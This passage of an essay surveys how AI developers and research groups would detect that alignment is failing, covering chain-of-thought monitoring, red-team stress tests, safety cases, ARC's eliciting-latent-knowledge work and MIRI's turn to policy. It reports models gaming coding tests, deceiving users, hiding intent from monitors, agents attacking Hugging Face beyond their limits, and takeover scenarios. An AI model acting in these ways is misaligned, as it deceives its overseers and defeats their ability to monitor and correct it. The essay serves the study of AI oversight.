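Leike called a large gap "very worrying". He said it means either that the method of supervision has a serious fault and misses many problems, or that the assistant isn't trying very hard to help and so isn't very aligned. A small gap is somewhat reassuring. If one copy of a model hid a trap in some code, a second copy asked to review the code would presumably recognise the trap, and a model with a small gap usually reports what it recognises.

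The size of the gap isn't enough by itself, as three invented results show.

| Flaws the trained copy detects, out of 100 | Flaws the model reports | Gap | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 20 | The model leaves out much of what it can detect |
| 80 | 78 | 2 | The model reports nearly everything it can detect, which is most of the flaws |
| 30 | 28 | 2 | The model reports nearly everything it can detect, but 70 flaws go undetected |

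The gap in the last row is as small as in the row above, but it offers little reassurance, because a copy of the model that comes to the code fresh may not see a trap that another copy planted.

The method also assumes that training the copy brings out whatever the model knows. Leike thought this was reasonable because the training can adjust every part of the network. As a rough illustration, he imagined that a single neuron held the answer. Each labelled example could then rule out about half of the remaining neurons, so finding the right one among a billion would take about 30 examples. He added that networks don't really work this way.

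Filan objected that the copy might learn to recognise things that look like problems to people rather than real problems. Leike replied that people could check the stated reason why the altered version is worse, which is much easier than finding the flaw. He conceded that this isn't truly an answer key.

OpenAI had tried the idea on summaries a year earlier. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained each model to write summaries, judge whether a summary contained a flaw, and criticise it. Since one model did all three, any information it had about a mistake when writing should also have been available when it criticised. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the kingdom is in a video game. The researchers also used puzzles such as adding six-digit numbers, where a program can check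 both the answer and the criticism.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful criticism, even though their own answers were harder to criticise. Reviewers with the model's help found 50% more of the flaws that people had deliberately put into misleading summaries. But there was no clear trend of models' ability to explain flaws catching up with their ability to detect them, and the researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate".

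The gap is the same size whether a model can't put its knowledge into words, and so needs better training, or chooses not to, and so is misaligned. It is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show the cause. It is still a better signpost than most, because a company could measure it on every new model and publish the result. Leike didn't say how large a gap should make OpenAI change course.

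### How Google DeepMind would find out that its plan is wrong

Google DeepMind has a more general method for testing its reasons for confidence, which Shah and colleagues call an alignment stress test. A separate red team takes the argument that a safety method works, picks out a property the argument depends on, and tries to find a case where that property fails.

Shah and colleagues give the example of the claim that training a model on human feedback makes it honest. The claim isn't limited to particular situations, so the red team may test any situation it likes. Researchers can also give the red team unrealistic advantages, so that the test is harsher than anything the model will meet in use. A counterexample shows that the method has a weakness. If a capable and well-motivated team finds none, that is some evidence for the method, but the team may have missed an attack. They say these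 tests are better at showing that a plan has weaknesses than at guaranteeing that a model is aligned.

They describe a case from computer vision in which a method for looking inside a model failed. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected how a model classified it, and researchers used these maps to see what the model had learned. In 2018, Adebayo and others replaced the trained values in parts of a model's network with random ones, which erased what those parts had learned. Some kinds of map still looked much the same after some parts were randomised, so people who relied on those maps were looking at something that barely depended on what the model had learned there.

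Stress tests provide evidence for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a model won't cause severe harm through misalignment.

| Kind of safety case | The argument | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried | Tests show that it has the necessary abilities |
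| Supervision | People or monitoring systems would notice a harmful action and prevent the harm | The monitoring systems are themselves misaligned and don't report what they see |
| Incentives | Training rewarded the intended goal, so the model pursues it | The model meets situations that its training didn't cover |
| Understanding | Analysis of the finished model shows that it produces only safe outputs | Nobody understands the model well enough |

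The inability case is the simplest, because it doesn't require the company to trust the model. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought it was appropriate for current models, but warned that it "may stop applying soon". They said the understanding case was far off, and that it was unclear how anyone could show that training had covered enough situations for the incentives case. Once the inability case no longer works, a company therefore has to rely heavily on supervision.

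OpenAI may no longer be able to argue that its models couldn't cause severe harm. In *Path to Astra*, the company said that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new weaknesses in many well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack them, without needing human direction at every stage. Astra may still be incapable of severe harm as Shah and colleagues define it, because their definition requires significant harm to humanity. But it would be hard to argue convincingly that such a model couldn't do great damage if it tried. An argument that it won't get the tools and access it would need is about supervision rather than inability.

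Shah and colleagues list the four cases but don't say what Google DeepMind would do if it could no longer make any of them. The implication is that it would have no argument that the system is safe. That ought to be a reason not to build or release the system, but readers have to infer that Google DeepMind wouldn't go ahead.

### Reading the model's reasoning

OpenAI has relied heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring to supervise its models. A second AI system reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers and looks for signs of bad intentions. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that this had caught models cheating on the tests in coding tasks, deceiving users, and giving up when a problem was too hard. OpenAI thought such monitoring might be one of the few tools people would have to oversee superhuman models.

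The same work showed how easily developers could spoil the tool. When OpenAI penalised models for "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent. The reasoning is useful as evidence only as long as nobody trains the model to make it look good. Leike wanted to keep validation out of training because of this general problem.

Pachocki says that OpenAI understood this when it developed its first reasoning models, and has since tried to keep to a rule of not supervising the reasoning. This is partly why it hid o1-preview's reasoning from users, presumably because a company that shows customers a model's reasoning will want to tidy it up. He admits that OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on the reasoning, but says that monitoring was the bigger priority.

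Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere contributed to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but imperfect because some misbehaviour goes unnoticed. Gizmodo noted in its report on Astra that the paper, which Pachocki co-wrote, had also described the method as "fragile".

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced tests of how well a model can be monitored by reading its reasoning, and studied how this changes as models think for longer and receive more training. A company that repeats such tests on each new model can see whether its main monitoring method is becoming less reliable, rather than finding out after an accident.

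Nine months later, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the finding from Astra's model card, the document in which OpenAI describes the model and its test results. Astra also did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most output lengths.

### Pachocki's three reasons

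Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on OpenAI's website on 6 September 2026, three days after the company began releasing Astra. He wrote that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons.

First, models now do more complicated work than o1-preview did. Their reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to separate what it trains from what it leaves alone. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, models have become much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning, so more of what they can do never appears in the text that a monitor reads.

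OpenAI can't simply avoid these problems, because customers want models that use tools and work with other people, and better basic training is one of the main ways to make a model more useful. If Pachocki is right about the causes, the improvements companies want also weaken the tool. He doesn't think the difficulties are necessarily insurmountable. He hopes researchers can learn how different kinds of training affect the written reasoning, and combine reading it with monitors that look directly at the activity inside the network. He still expects AI progress to be limited more and more by how much confidence people have in monitoring.

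In the same essay he reports that Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both statements may well be true, but the decline in monitoring makes it harder to be sure about the improvement. Suppose the old model misbehaved in 100 of 10,000 tasks and the monitor caught 90 of the cases. In the same number of tasks, the monitor catches only 45 cases from the new model. Whether the new model misbehaved less often depends on how many cases the monitor missed.

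| Share of misbehaviour the monitor now catches | Cases it caught | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as before | 45 | 50 |
| 45% | 45 | 100 |
| 30% | 45 | 150 |

The new model could be twice as well behaved as the old one, no better, or considerably worse. The numbers in this example are invented. OpenAI can also judge a model by what it does, so its claim about Astra doesn't depend on written reasoning alone. But when the company introduced its tests of monitorability, it said that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

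Pachocki says that being able to test alignment techniques by experiment is arguably even more important than the techniques themselves, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models carry what they learn into new situations. On that view, a model that is better aligned but harder to check isn't clearly an improvement.

OpenAI went ahead with the release of Astra, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. It also said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. According to Gizmodo, the company promised additional chain-of-thought monitoring to detect and contain misaligned actions. More monitoring can catch some of what each check misses, but it helps much less when the checks cover the same chain of thought and the important reasoning isn't written there.

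### Whether the condition of 2023 has been met

OpenAI's Superalignment deadline, the middle of 2027, hasn't passed yet, though the company disbanded the team long ago. But OpenAI is clearly in the situation the footnote describes, without a very high level of confidence in its solutions. Pachocki, its chief scientist, believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. If he isn't convinced, the company can hardly have convinced the wider community.

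Both assumptions that OpenAI thought might break have also become more doubtful. One is that training carries over well to real use. Pachocki discusses the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to one limit they had learned, not to manipulate people, but took other actions that were out of bounds and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The other assumption is that models can't detect and undermine supervision during training. Pachocki's second reason, that models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, bears directly on this, although models with that ability won't necessarily use it against the people in charge.

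The essay is only one man's assessment. He hopes that researchers can repair the monitoring, and he says that OpenAI's alignment techniques have made real progress. Monitoring becoming less reliable doesn't show that alignment is unsolvable, or even that Astra is misaligned. And "at maximum speed" doesn't rule out continuing more slowly, which is roughly what he recommends.

None of that is a defence by the footnote's standard, though, because OpenAI had said that a solution has to convince other people. So I think the condition holds for now, in the sense that OpenAI lacks the confidence it said it would need. It's less clear that OpenAI has done what it promised to do in that case.

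The only plans are in Pachocki's essay. He wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry has shared safety bars, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also wants governments to make coordination on AI development a top priority, and OpenAI to build up safety cases for more capable systems, partly with the help of automated research. This is much more specific than "plan appropriately", but most of it depends on others agreeing.

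Pachocki also gives the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, which is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. In Leike's frightening case, there was commercial pressure to go ahead while experts were unsure. Pachocki's argument, much like Filan's, adds a safety reason to go ahead, and it grows stronger as rival systems improve. He warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness. But neither he nor OpenAI in 2023 said how much confidence would be needed to train the next model.

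## Conditions stated in the agendas of alignment research nonprofits

Research nonprofits don't train the most powerful models, so they can't promise to stop training them. But their research agendas depend on assumptions, and a group can say in advance what result would make it give up its agenda. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) comes fairly close to doing this. Paul Christiano founded ARC after leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation credits him with foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. ARC works on what to do if such methods break down.

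### Rejecting a method on paper

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first evaluates alignment algorithms on paper, whereas many alignment researchers start by testing a technique on a model. ARC rejects an algorithm if its researchers can see "any plausible story" about how it eventually breaks down, which rules out most proposals before anyone has written code. ARC admits that it may also miss methods that work only because of some feature real models happen to have.

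Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe this as a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a way of training an AI system.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the AI reasons and how people label its training data.
3. The builder says what a well-trained model would do in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad model that the same training could produce instead.
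5. The builder tries to show that the breaker's story is implausible. If this works, the breaker needs a new story, and if it doesn't, the builder needs a new proposal.

The breaker's story can be very unlikely, as long as it is not contradictory or physically impossible. The builder's method can use only a little more computing power than training the same system without it, so a safe method that needs ten times as much counts as a failure.

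Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they feared that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They also thought the worst case might be easier to solve than the real one, because they could work quickly on simplified examples without waiting for experiments.

### The diamond in the vault

Their main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose video gets the best rating.

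Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But the predictor must have taken the tampering into account to predict what the camera would show. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the system to report such information. Leike's gap between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws it reports is a measurable form of the same problem.

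The obvious solution is to add a "reporter" that answers questions using the predictor's calculations. People train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can see what happened, and hope it also answers honestly in hard cases.

The breaker points out that this training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. In easy cases the person is right, so the two give identical answers. When a clever plan has removed the diamond but left the video looking normal, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it's safe.

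Suppose the training data contain 1,000 questions. If people label them all correctly, both reporters, the honest translator and the simulator, score 1,000, so the scores don't favour the translator. If people get five wrong, the simulator copies their mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the translator scores 995, so the mistakes push training towards the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues then try to collect better data, and the breaker defeats each attempt.

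| What the builder proposes | Why it helps | How the breaker defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels what really happened | The labels cover tampering that a viewer would miss | The reporter simulates a very thorough person who checks for every trick people might think of |
| AI assistants help the operator to understand the world better | The labels cover tricks that people couldn't have thought of alone | Ordinary training may learn about the world more cheaply than anything like science, so the predictor still knows tricks that nobody understands |
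| People adopt the best model of the world that the same computing budget can find | People catch up with the predictor | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people can't use it to label anything |

In the example for the first proposal, people could find a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A viewer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copied this viewer would lose marks, but one that checked all hundred weaknesses would not. The reporter that checked them all would fail only later, when the AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person knew.

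For the second, they compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with one that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The version that explains might cost so much more to train that its builder couldn't afford it.

To win, the breaker needs a wrong answer to a straightforward question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, that the model understands and has the information to answer correctly. A dispute over what the model "really" knows doesn't count. Christiano and colleagues also looked for ways to make training produce the translator when both reporters score equally well, such as rewarding speed, but found none that works in every case.

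ARC's research game can end with a method that seems to work on paper and is ready for practical tests, or with a situation that defeats every method anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that the problem ought to be solvable. The second outcome would be ARC's sign that alignment is very hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible. He and two colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

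If no worst-case solution exists, no affordable training method guarantees honest reports from every possible AI. But developers only need honest reports from the systems they build. Christiano and colleagues describe two hopes that optimists tend to have. One is that honesty in easy cases will carry over to hard ones in practice, or that some other practical method will work. The other is that weaker AI will help people reach a safer position, which is much like the hope behind OpenAI's automated researcher. Both hopes could still come true after a failure in the worst case, though developers would learn from that failure where to expect trouble and what to measure.

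### From reporting to explaining

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says that the 2021 problem made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC has since switched to trying to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does.

Testers usually estimate how often a model fails by running it on many inputs and counting the failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, they need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it misbehaves only when it isn't being tested, they may never see one. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the failure rate from the network's weights instead.

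In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an Alignment Research Center researcher gives his own view of the agenda. He has no exact definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, but the usual rule is that it never assumes unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. His example is estimating how many of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors.

Suppose someone checks 100 of these numbers and finds that 60 have an even number. Sampling suggests that about 60% of the billion do. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that half do and that the numbers are unrelated. The sample contains ten more than expected, so the estimator adds ten to half a billion. This is much closer to the truth, because mathematicians have proved that the share tends towards a half. They haven't proved that the numbers are unrelated, and if they are related, the estimate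 could be badly wrong. ARC believes there would then be a reason, which someone could add to the estimator as "advice".

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on random networks of that type. A trained network isn't random, so ARC plans to record the structure as training adds it and give this to the estimator as advice. The estimator would then calculate how likely the finished model is to cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model to lower that probability.

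| What the plan needs | How far ARC had got by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that beat sampling on random networks | One that works for a simple type of network with random inputs |
| A way to find structure and turn it into advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real inputs, such as what people type into ChatGPT | Very little work, though the questions are now well defined |
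| A mathematical statement of what the model should be aligned to | Very little recent work, and no chance of testing it for years |
| A way to tell when a model does well for the wrong reasons (optional) | Nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture |

The researcher expects that solving some toy examples of the second problem would be a huge win, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He doesn't say how long the failure would have to continue.

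He also gives a reason why the task might be impossible in its simplest form. Most cryptographers believe it's possible to scramble a program so that reading it reveals no more than running it. If a network's weights could hide its workings as thoroughly, no analysis of the finished model would help. ARC proposes watching the structure form during training, before anything could hide it. A proof that finished models are unreadable would therefore show only that inspecting a model after training isn't enough, not that alignment is impossible.

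### Two bets and a time limit

In August 2026, Christiano returned to lead ARC after working on AI safety in the US government. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) says that ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. He thinks this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain surprising results in the end. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. If that is true, a training process that can build a trillion-parameter model could find the explanation too. He gives the second bet less than even odds.

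He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027. Few of the signposts that laboratories have published have a time limit, and his is short enough for outsiders to remember.

Christiano also told a commenter that ARC is prepared to give up on a method if it "doesn't scale as well as the training process itself". ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own satisfaction, and he said that explaining those in AlgZoo, a set of tiny models ARC has published, would be a huge milestone. The commenter claimed to have calculated the exact accuracy of some of these models from their weights, but has kept the code private. ARC still decides what counts as an explanation, which matters less for a group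 with no product to sell, but it isn't free of incentives. In the post that gave 10% odds, it also advertised for a chief of staff and an automation lead, and said it would probably grow rapidly.

The promised response is the vaguest part. ARC says on its website that it will work on similar theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about whether they are tractable, or grows enough to branch out. Its long-term plans include experiments, work with laboratories, forecasting and policy, but it doesn't present any of these as a response to failure. Christiano doesn't say in his post what he would do either.

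### Whether ARC's failure would show a hard world

A project with a 10% chance of success will probably fail, so its failure is only weak evidence about how hard alignment is. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 25% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and that ARC has a 5% chance of success if they do and a 12% chance if they don't, perhaps because models are easier to understand in that case. If ARC fails, Bayes' rule raises the chance that existing methods break down from 25% to about 26.5%, which is hardly a reason for anyone to change course.

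ARC's failure would matter more as the loss of a backup. Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down in this way, and calls ARC's approach the most promising single plan for that case. He describes three things that could go wrong together:

- Training may reliably produce models that pursue whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details.
- Models may become able to take over in ways that people can't prevent.
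- People may be unable to tell whether their AI assistants have found a real threat or are crying wolf.

He says nobody knows when methods for supervising and containing models will stop working, though he expects them to fail at about the same time. Their failure would be a much better sign that alignment is very hard than any outcome of ARC's mathematical work, but it has no date or measurement attached. The third item is especially awkward because by then people could no longer trust a warning.

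If existing methods did break down, the world would need time to find others. Christiano expects it would have months or years rather than decades, and he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. He argues for working on ARC's problem now because people will be too busy with immediate threats by then.

A commenter found the 20–30% figure confusing because Christiano had also written that modern AI systems aren't aligned with human intent. The commenter asked how present methods could scale to superintelligence if they don't even work on present models. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He thought that existing systems won't take over and that developers could push existing methods much further. The commenter wasn't persuaded, and said that, as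 far as anyone could tell, recent hacking incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in all models, although developers had invested very different amounts in alignment.

Christiano added that the other 70–80% of worlds aren't safe either, because developers may apply workable methods badly. He thinks technical people should by default work on reducing that risk, which is one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's.

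ARC's research might not be enough to solve alignment even if it succeeds. Another commenter argued that no one can tell whether a model is aligned from its computation alone, because alignment depends on a person's intentions and circumstances. For example, following an instruction literally can be helpful or negligent, depending on facts that aren't in the model. An ARC researcher says the most neglected part of the agenda is deciding what to align models to.

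Christiano's answer to a question about chess shows how he hopes to manage without a definition. An explanation of a chess program would never state that the program isn't trying, but its estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where it wasn't. Similarly, the estimated chance that an incident would look horribly wrong if people investigated it would jump when a model began to take over. This method fails if the takeover is so thorough that an investigation would find nothing. This is the problem of the diamond and the camera again, and he admits that it needs further philosophical work.

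### Plans for different amounts of political will

ARC asks which technical assumptions might fail. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to detect and contain dangerous AI systems, instead focuses on how much people are willing to do about the problem. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five plans, A to E, each for a lower level of political will than the one before.

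In Plan D, a company's leaders give little support, and a small internal team with limited computing power tries to get useful research out of AI and prepare a plausibly safe handover of work to it. In Plan E, hardly anyone is working on the problem, so the priority is to increase political will. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He concludes that people should mainly try to improve Plans C and D, where a company's staff and leaders matter most.

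The technical problem may be the same in all five plans, yet the risk is about ten times higher in the worst plan than in the best. If a research breakthrough halved the risk in every plan, Plan E would still have a risk of 37.5%, more than five times that of Plan A without the breakthrough. On these estimates, a world can be dangerous mainly because people won't spend enough money or time on safety, even if alignment is only moderately difficult. Signs of this include budgets, staff numbers and whether a company accepts delays, which are easier for outsiders to observe than a model's intentions.

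Political will could also change suddenly, for example if a company caught its model trying to escape, though it isn't obvious that the company would stop. On its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic has described a procedure for when audits show signs of misalignment. Researchers quickly look for the cause, undo as much of the model's later training as necessary, and try again. If they repeatedly fail in consistent ways, they change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. This plan for changing course is clearer than the one in Anthropic's 2023 essay, but a single attempted escape would lead only to retraining, and the procedure doesn't specify how many failures count as "repeatedly".

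In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects developers in general to detect the problem, regain control and retrain the model. A model that tries to avoid penalties would then have a reason to avoid detection next time. He also thinks that seeing how current methods fail won't necessarily suggest how to fix them. In his view, a model that tries to take over the US government is smarter than one that tries to hack into Hugging Face for a reward, but does not differ from it in any conceptually surprising way. If he is right, there is little point in waiting for a stranger warning than the one in July.

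### What a group without frontier models can promise

If the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which lists five full-time researchers, concludes that alignment is very hard, it can only abandon a method and explain why, whereas a company can stop training its models. ARC would give up far less than a large company that paused, so its promise is easier to believe, but keeping it doesn't make anyone safer unless someone else acts on the explanation.

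Nonprofits also depend on companies for some of their evidence. Redwood Research reports that one of its employees and one from METR spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch for misaligned behaviour by its internal agents. An outside group can run such a test only if the company gives it access, and a company with something to hide has less reason to do so.

Christiano has since tried to persuade a company from the inside. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He estimates that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warns that these are subjective beliefs.

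The statement is more direct than most warnings from the laboratories. He expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it without more robust alignment. He thinks an acceptable level of risk would need coordination within and between countries, although developers can do a lot alone, including slowing down as necessary. He wants the rest of the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. But he doesn't say what conditions would require slowing down, or what he would do if OpenAI ignored him.

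His new position has limits. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company and holds a significant stake in it, so the directors he has to convince are responsible for an asset that a long pause could make less valuable. On the company's own board he is a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, but will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. MIRI, which turned from technical research to policy, chose to address governments and the public rather than seek influence inside a company.

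## MIRI's turn from technical research to policy, 2020 to 2024

MIRI is the clearest example of an alignment organisation that changed course because it judged the problem too hard to solve in the time left. From 2013 it worked mainly on the theory and engineering of AI that people could align. Since 2023 it has put policy and communications first, and it wants an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

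MIRI had changed direction before. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. After looking into the question, he concluded that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI took up alignment. That change of strategy plainly followed from a change of belief. The turn to policy is harder to classify, because MIRI already thought alignment was very hard when it was doing technical research.

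### The research programme that failed

In 2017 MIRI started a new research programme, most of which it kept private. Nate Soares, then its executive director, was most excited by an attempt to build new foundations for AI that didn't rely on gradient descent. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, adjusts the network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors, and it produces a system whose workings nobody designed. MIRI hoped to find forms of machine reasoning that people could understand from the start.

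At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing results. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He wasn't sure why. MIRI might have done the research badly, the theory behind it might have been flawed, or the subject might be that difficult. Only the last would show that alignment is hard for everybody.

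MIRI turned to policy partly because its technical research was going too slowly. Soares said that alignment researchers work under a deadline, since somebody may build AGI before they finish. In his view, a project that would probably succeed in forty years may therefore be worth less than one with a small chance of succeeding in ten, and if work is going slowly enough, it's better to give up and try something else.

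MIRI listed some research options it might pursue next. It could become a home for many different approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry ideas from the failed programme into later work. MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their own best project and were also pessimistic about most of other groups' alignment proposals, but the update didn't mention asking governments to stop AI development.

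### Two years without a main plan

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better ideas, supporting research on a smaller scale, and writing up its views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that people could only hope for a surprise that proved part of his thinking wrong.

For April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". He argued that humanity would very probably fail to solve alignment, and that people should judge their work by how much it raised the log odds of survival. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the title was a joke and MIRI had adopted no such strategy, but that the pessimism was sincere.

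The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds counts as one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. The two gains therefore count equally, although the first adds 0.1 percentage points and the second adds 17. The scale gives people a reason to keep working when their chances look tiny, and Yudkowsky offered it largely as an emotional aid. It doesn't change which project is best, because from any given starting point the project that raises the odds most also raises the probability most.

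The post also described how a company might respond to a warning. Somebody at a laboratory uses the best available tools to look inside a model and reports, with a lot of guesswork, that it may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they should do, and nobody knows how to build a model that wouldn't. They carry on because the evidence is uncertain and competitors are close behind, and the warning signal soon disappears. In this story the warning is correct, but the company has no alternative plan ready.

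*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted the gloomy premises for the sake of argument but objected to the mood, calling the phrase demotivating. Its title comes from card games, where playing to your outs means playing as if the card you need will come.

In another 2022 post, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky did not claim that any of the problems he listed would be impossible for ordinary human science to solve in a hundred years. As an example of a simple solution that took decades to find, he gave the function that sets how strongly each unit in a neural network responds. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, which is complicated and fragile. Researchers eventually found that a much simpler function, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, works far better. He thinks alignment will also have simple, reliable solutions, but that people will have to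 make their first critical attempt before anyone has found them.

### What happened in 2023

In the "Death With Dignity" post, Yudkowsky predicted that in the end nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger. Within a year this looked too pessimistic. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, and his February 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast was received better than MIRI expected.

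In March he published an article in TIME magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. It was TIME's most visited page for a week. It was controversial because he wanted governments to be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by military force. In a forum discussion of the article, one participant pointed out that he was proposing a policy for certain circumstances, not calling for an immediate strike.

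MIRI changed its leadership at about the same time. Malo Bourgon, who had run its daily operations for years, took on the senior role as a trial in February and officially in June. Soares became president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. When MIRI announced this in October, Soares said that morale had been low in recent years and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths. Greater awareness of AI had since opened up new social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

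The announcement said that technical research was no longer MIRI's top priority, "at least for the foreseeable future". But the board gave Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon separate budgets for technical research, because they disagreed about which research was promising. On 29 November, in a written statement for a Senate meeting on AI, Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, still introduced MIRI as a nonprofit that studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. At that meeting, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer asked the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. Bourgon wrote afterwards that MIRI wouldn't have predicted this at the start of the year.

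### The reasons MIRI gave

In January 2024 Bourgon wrote that MIRI had until recently put much more hope in some technical solution than in a treaty, because the difficulties of a treaty were so obvious. He said MIRI changed its mind because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its publicity had gone fairly well. He also listed the developments of 2023 that had pushed MIRI towards policy: the unexpected strength of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the reasonable reactions of the public and policymakers, and the growing number of AI scientists and company heads who took the risk of extinction seriously.

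None of those developments is a result about alignment. The table puts them beside the older reasons.

| What MIRI pointed to | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|
| Its main research programme largely failed | How hard alignment is, unless MIRI's methods or theory were at fault |
| The whole field had made little progress on what MIRI sees as the core of the problem | How hard alignment is, but also how few people had worked on that part |
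| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff expected | How much time is left |
| The public and policymakers listened | What governments might do |
| Well-known scientists and the heads of AI companies warned of extinction | What governments might do |

MIRI could also have learned something from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about how hard alignment is, since their developer used human feedback to make its models more helpful. Leike grew more optimistic in this period because that method had worked better than he expected. Bourgon's update mentions only how capable the models were. The two men disagree about whether success on systems weaker than people tells us much about stronger ones, so they could draw opposite conclusions from the same models.

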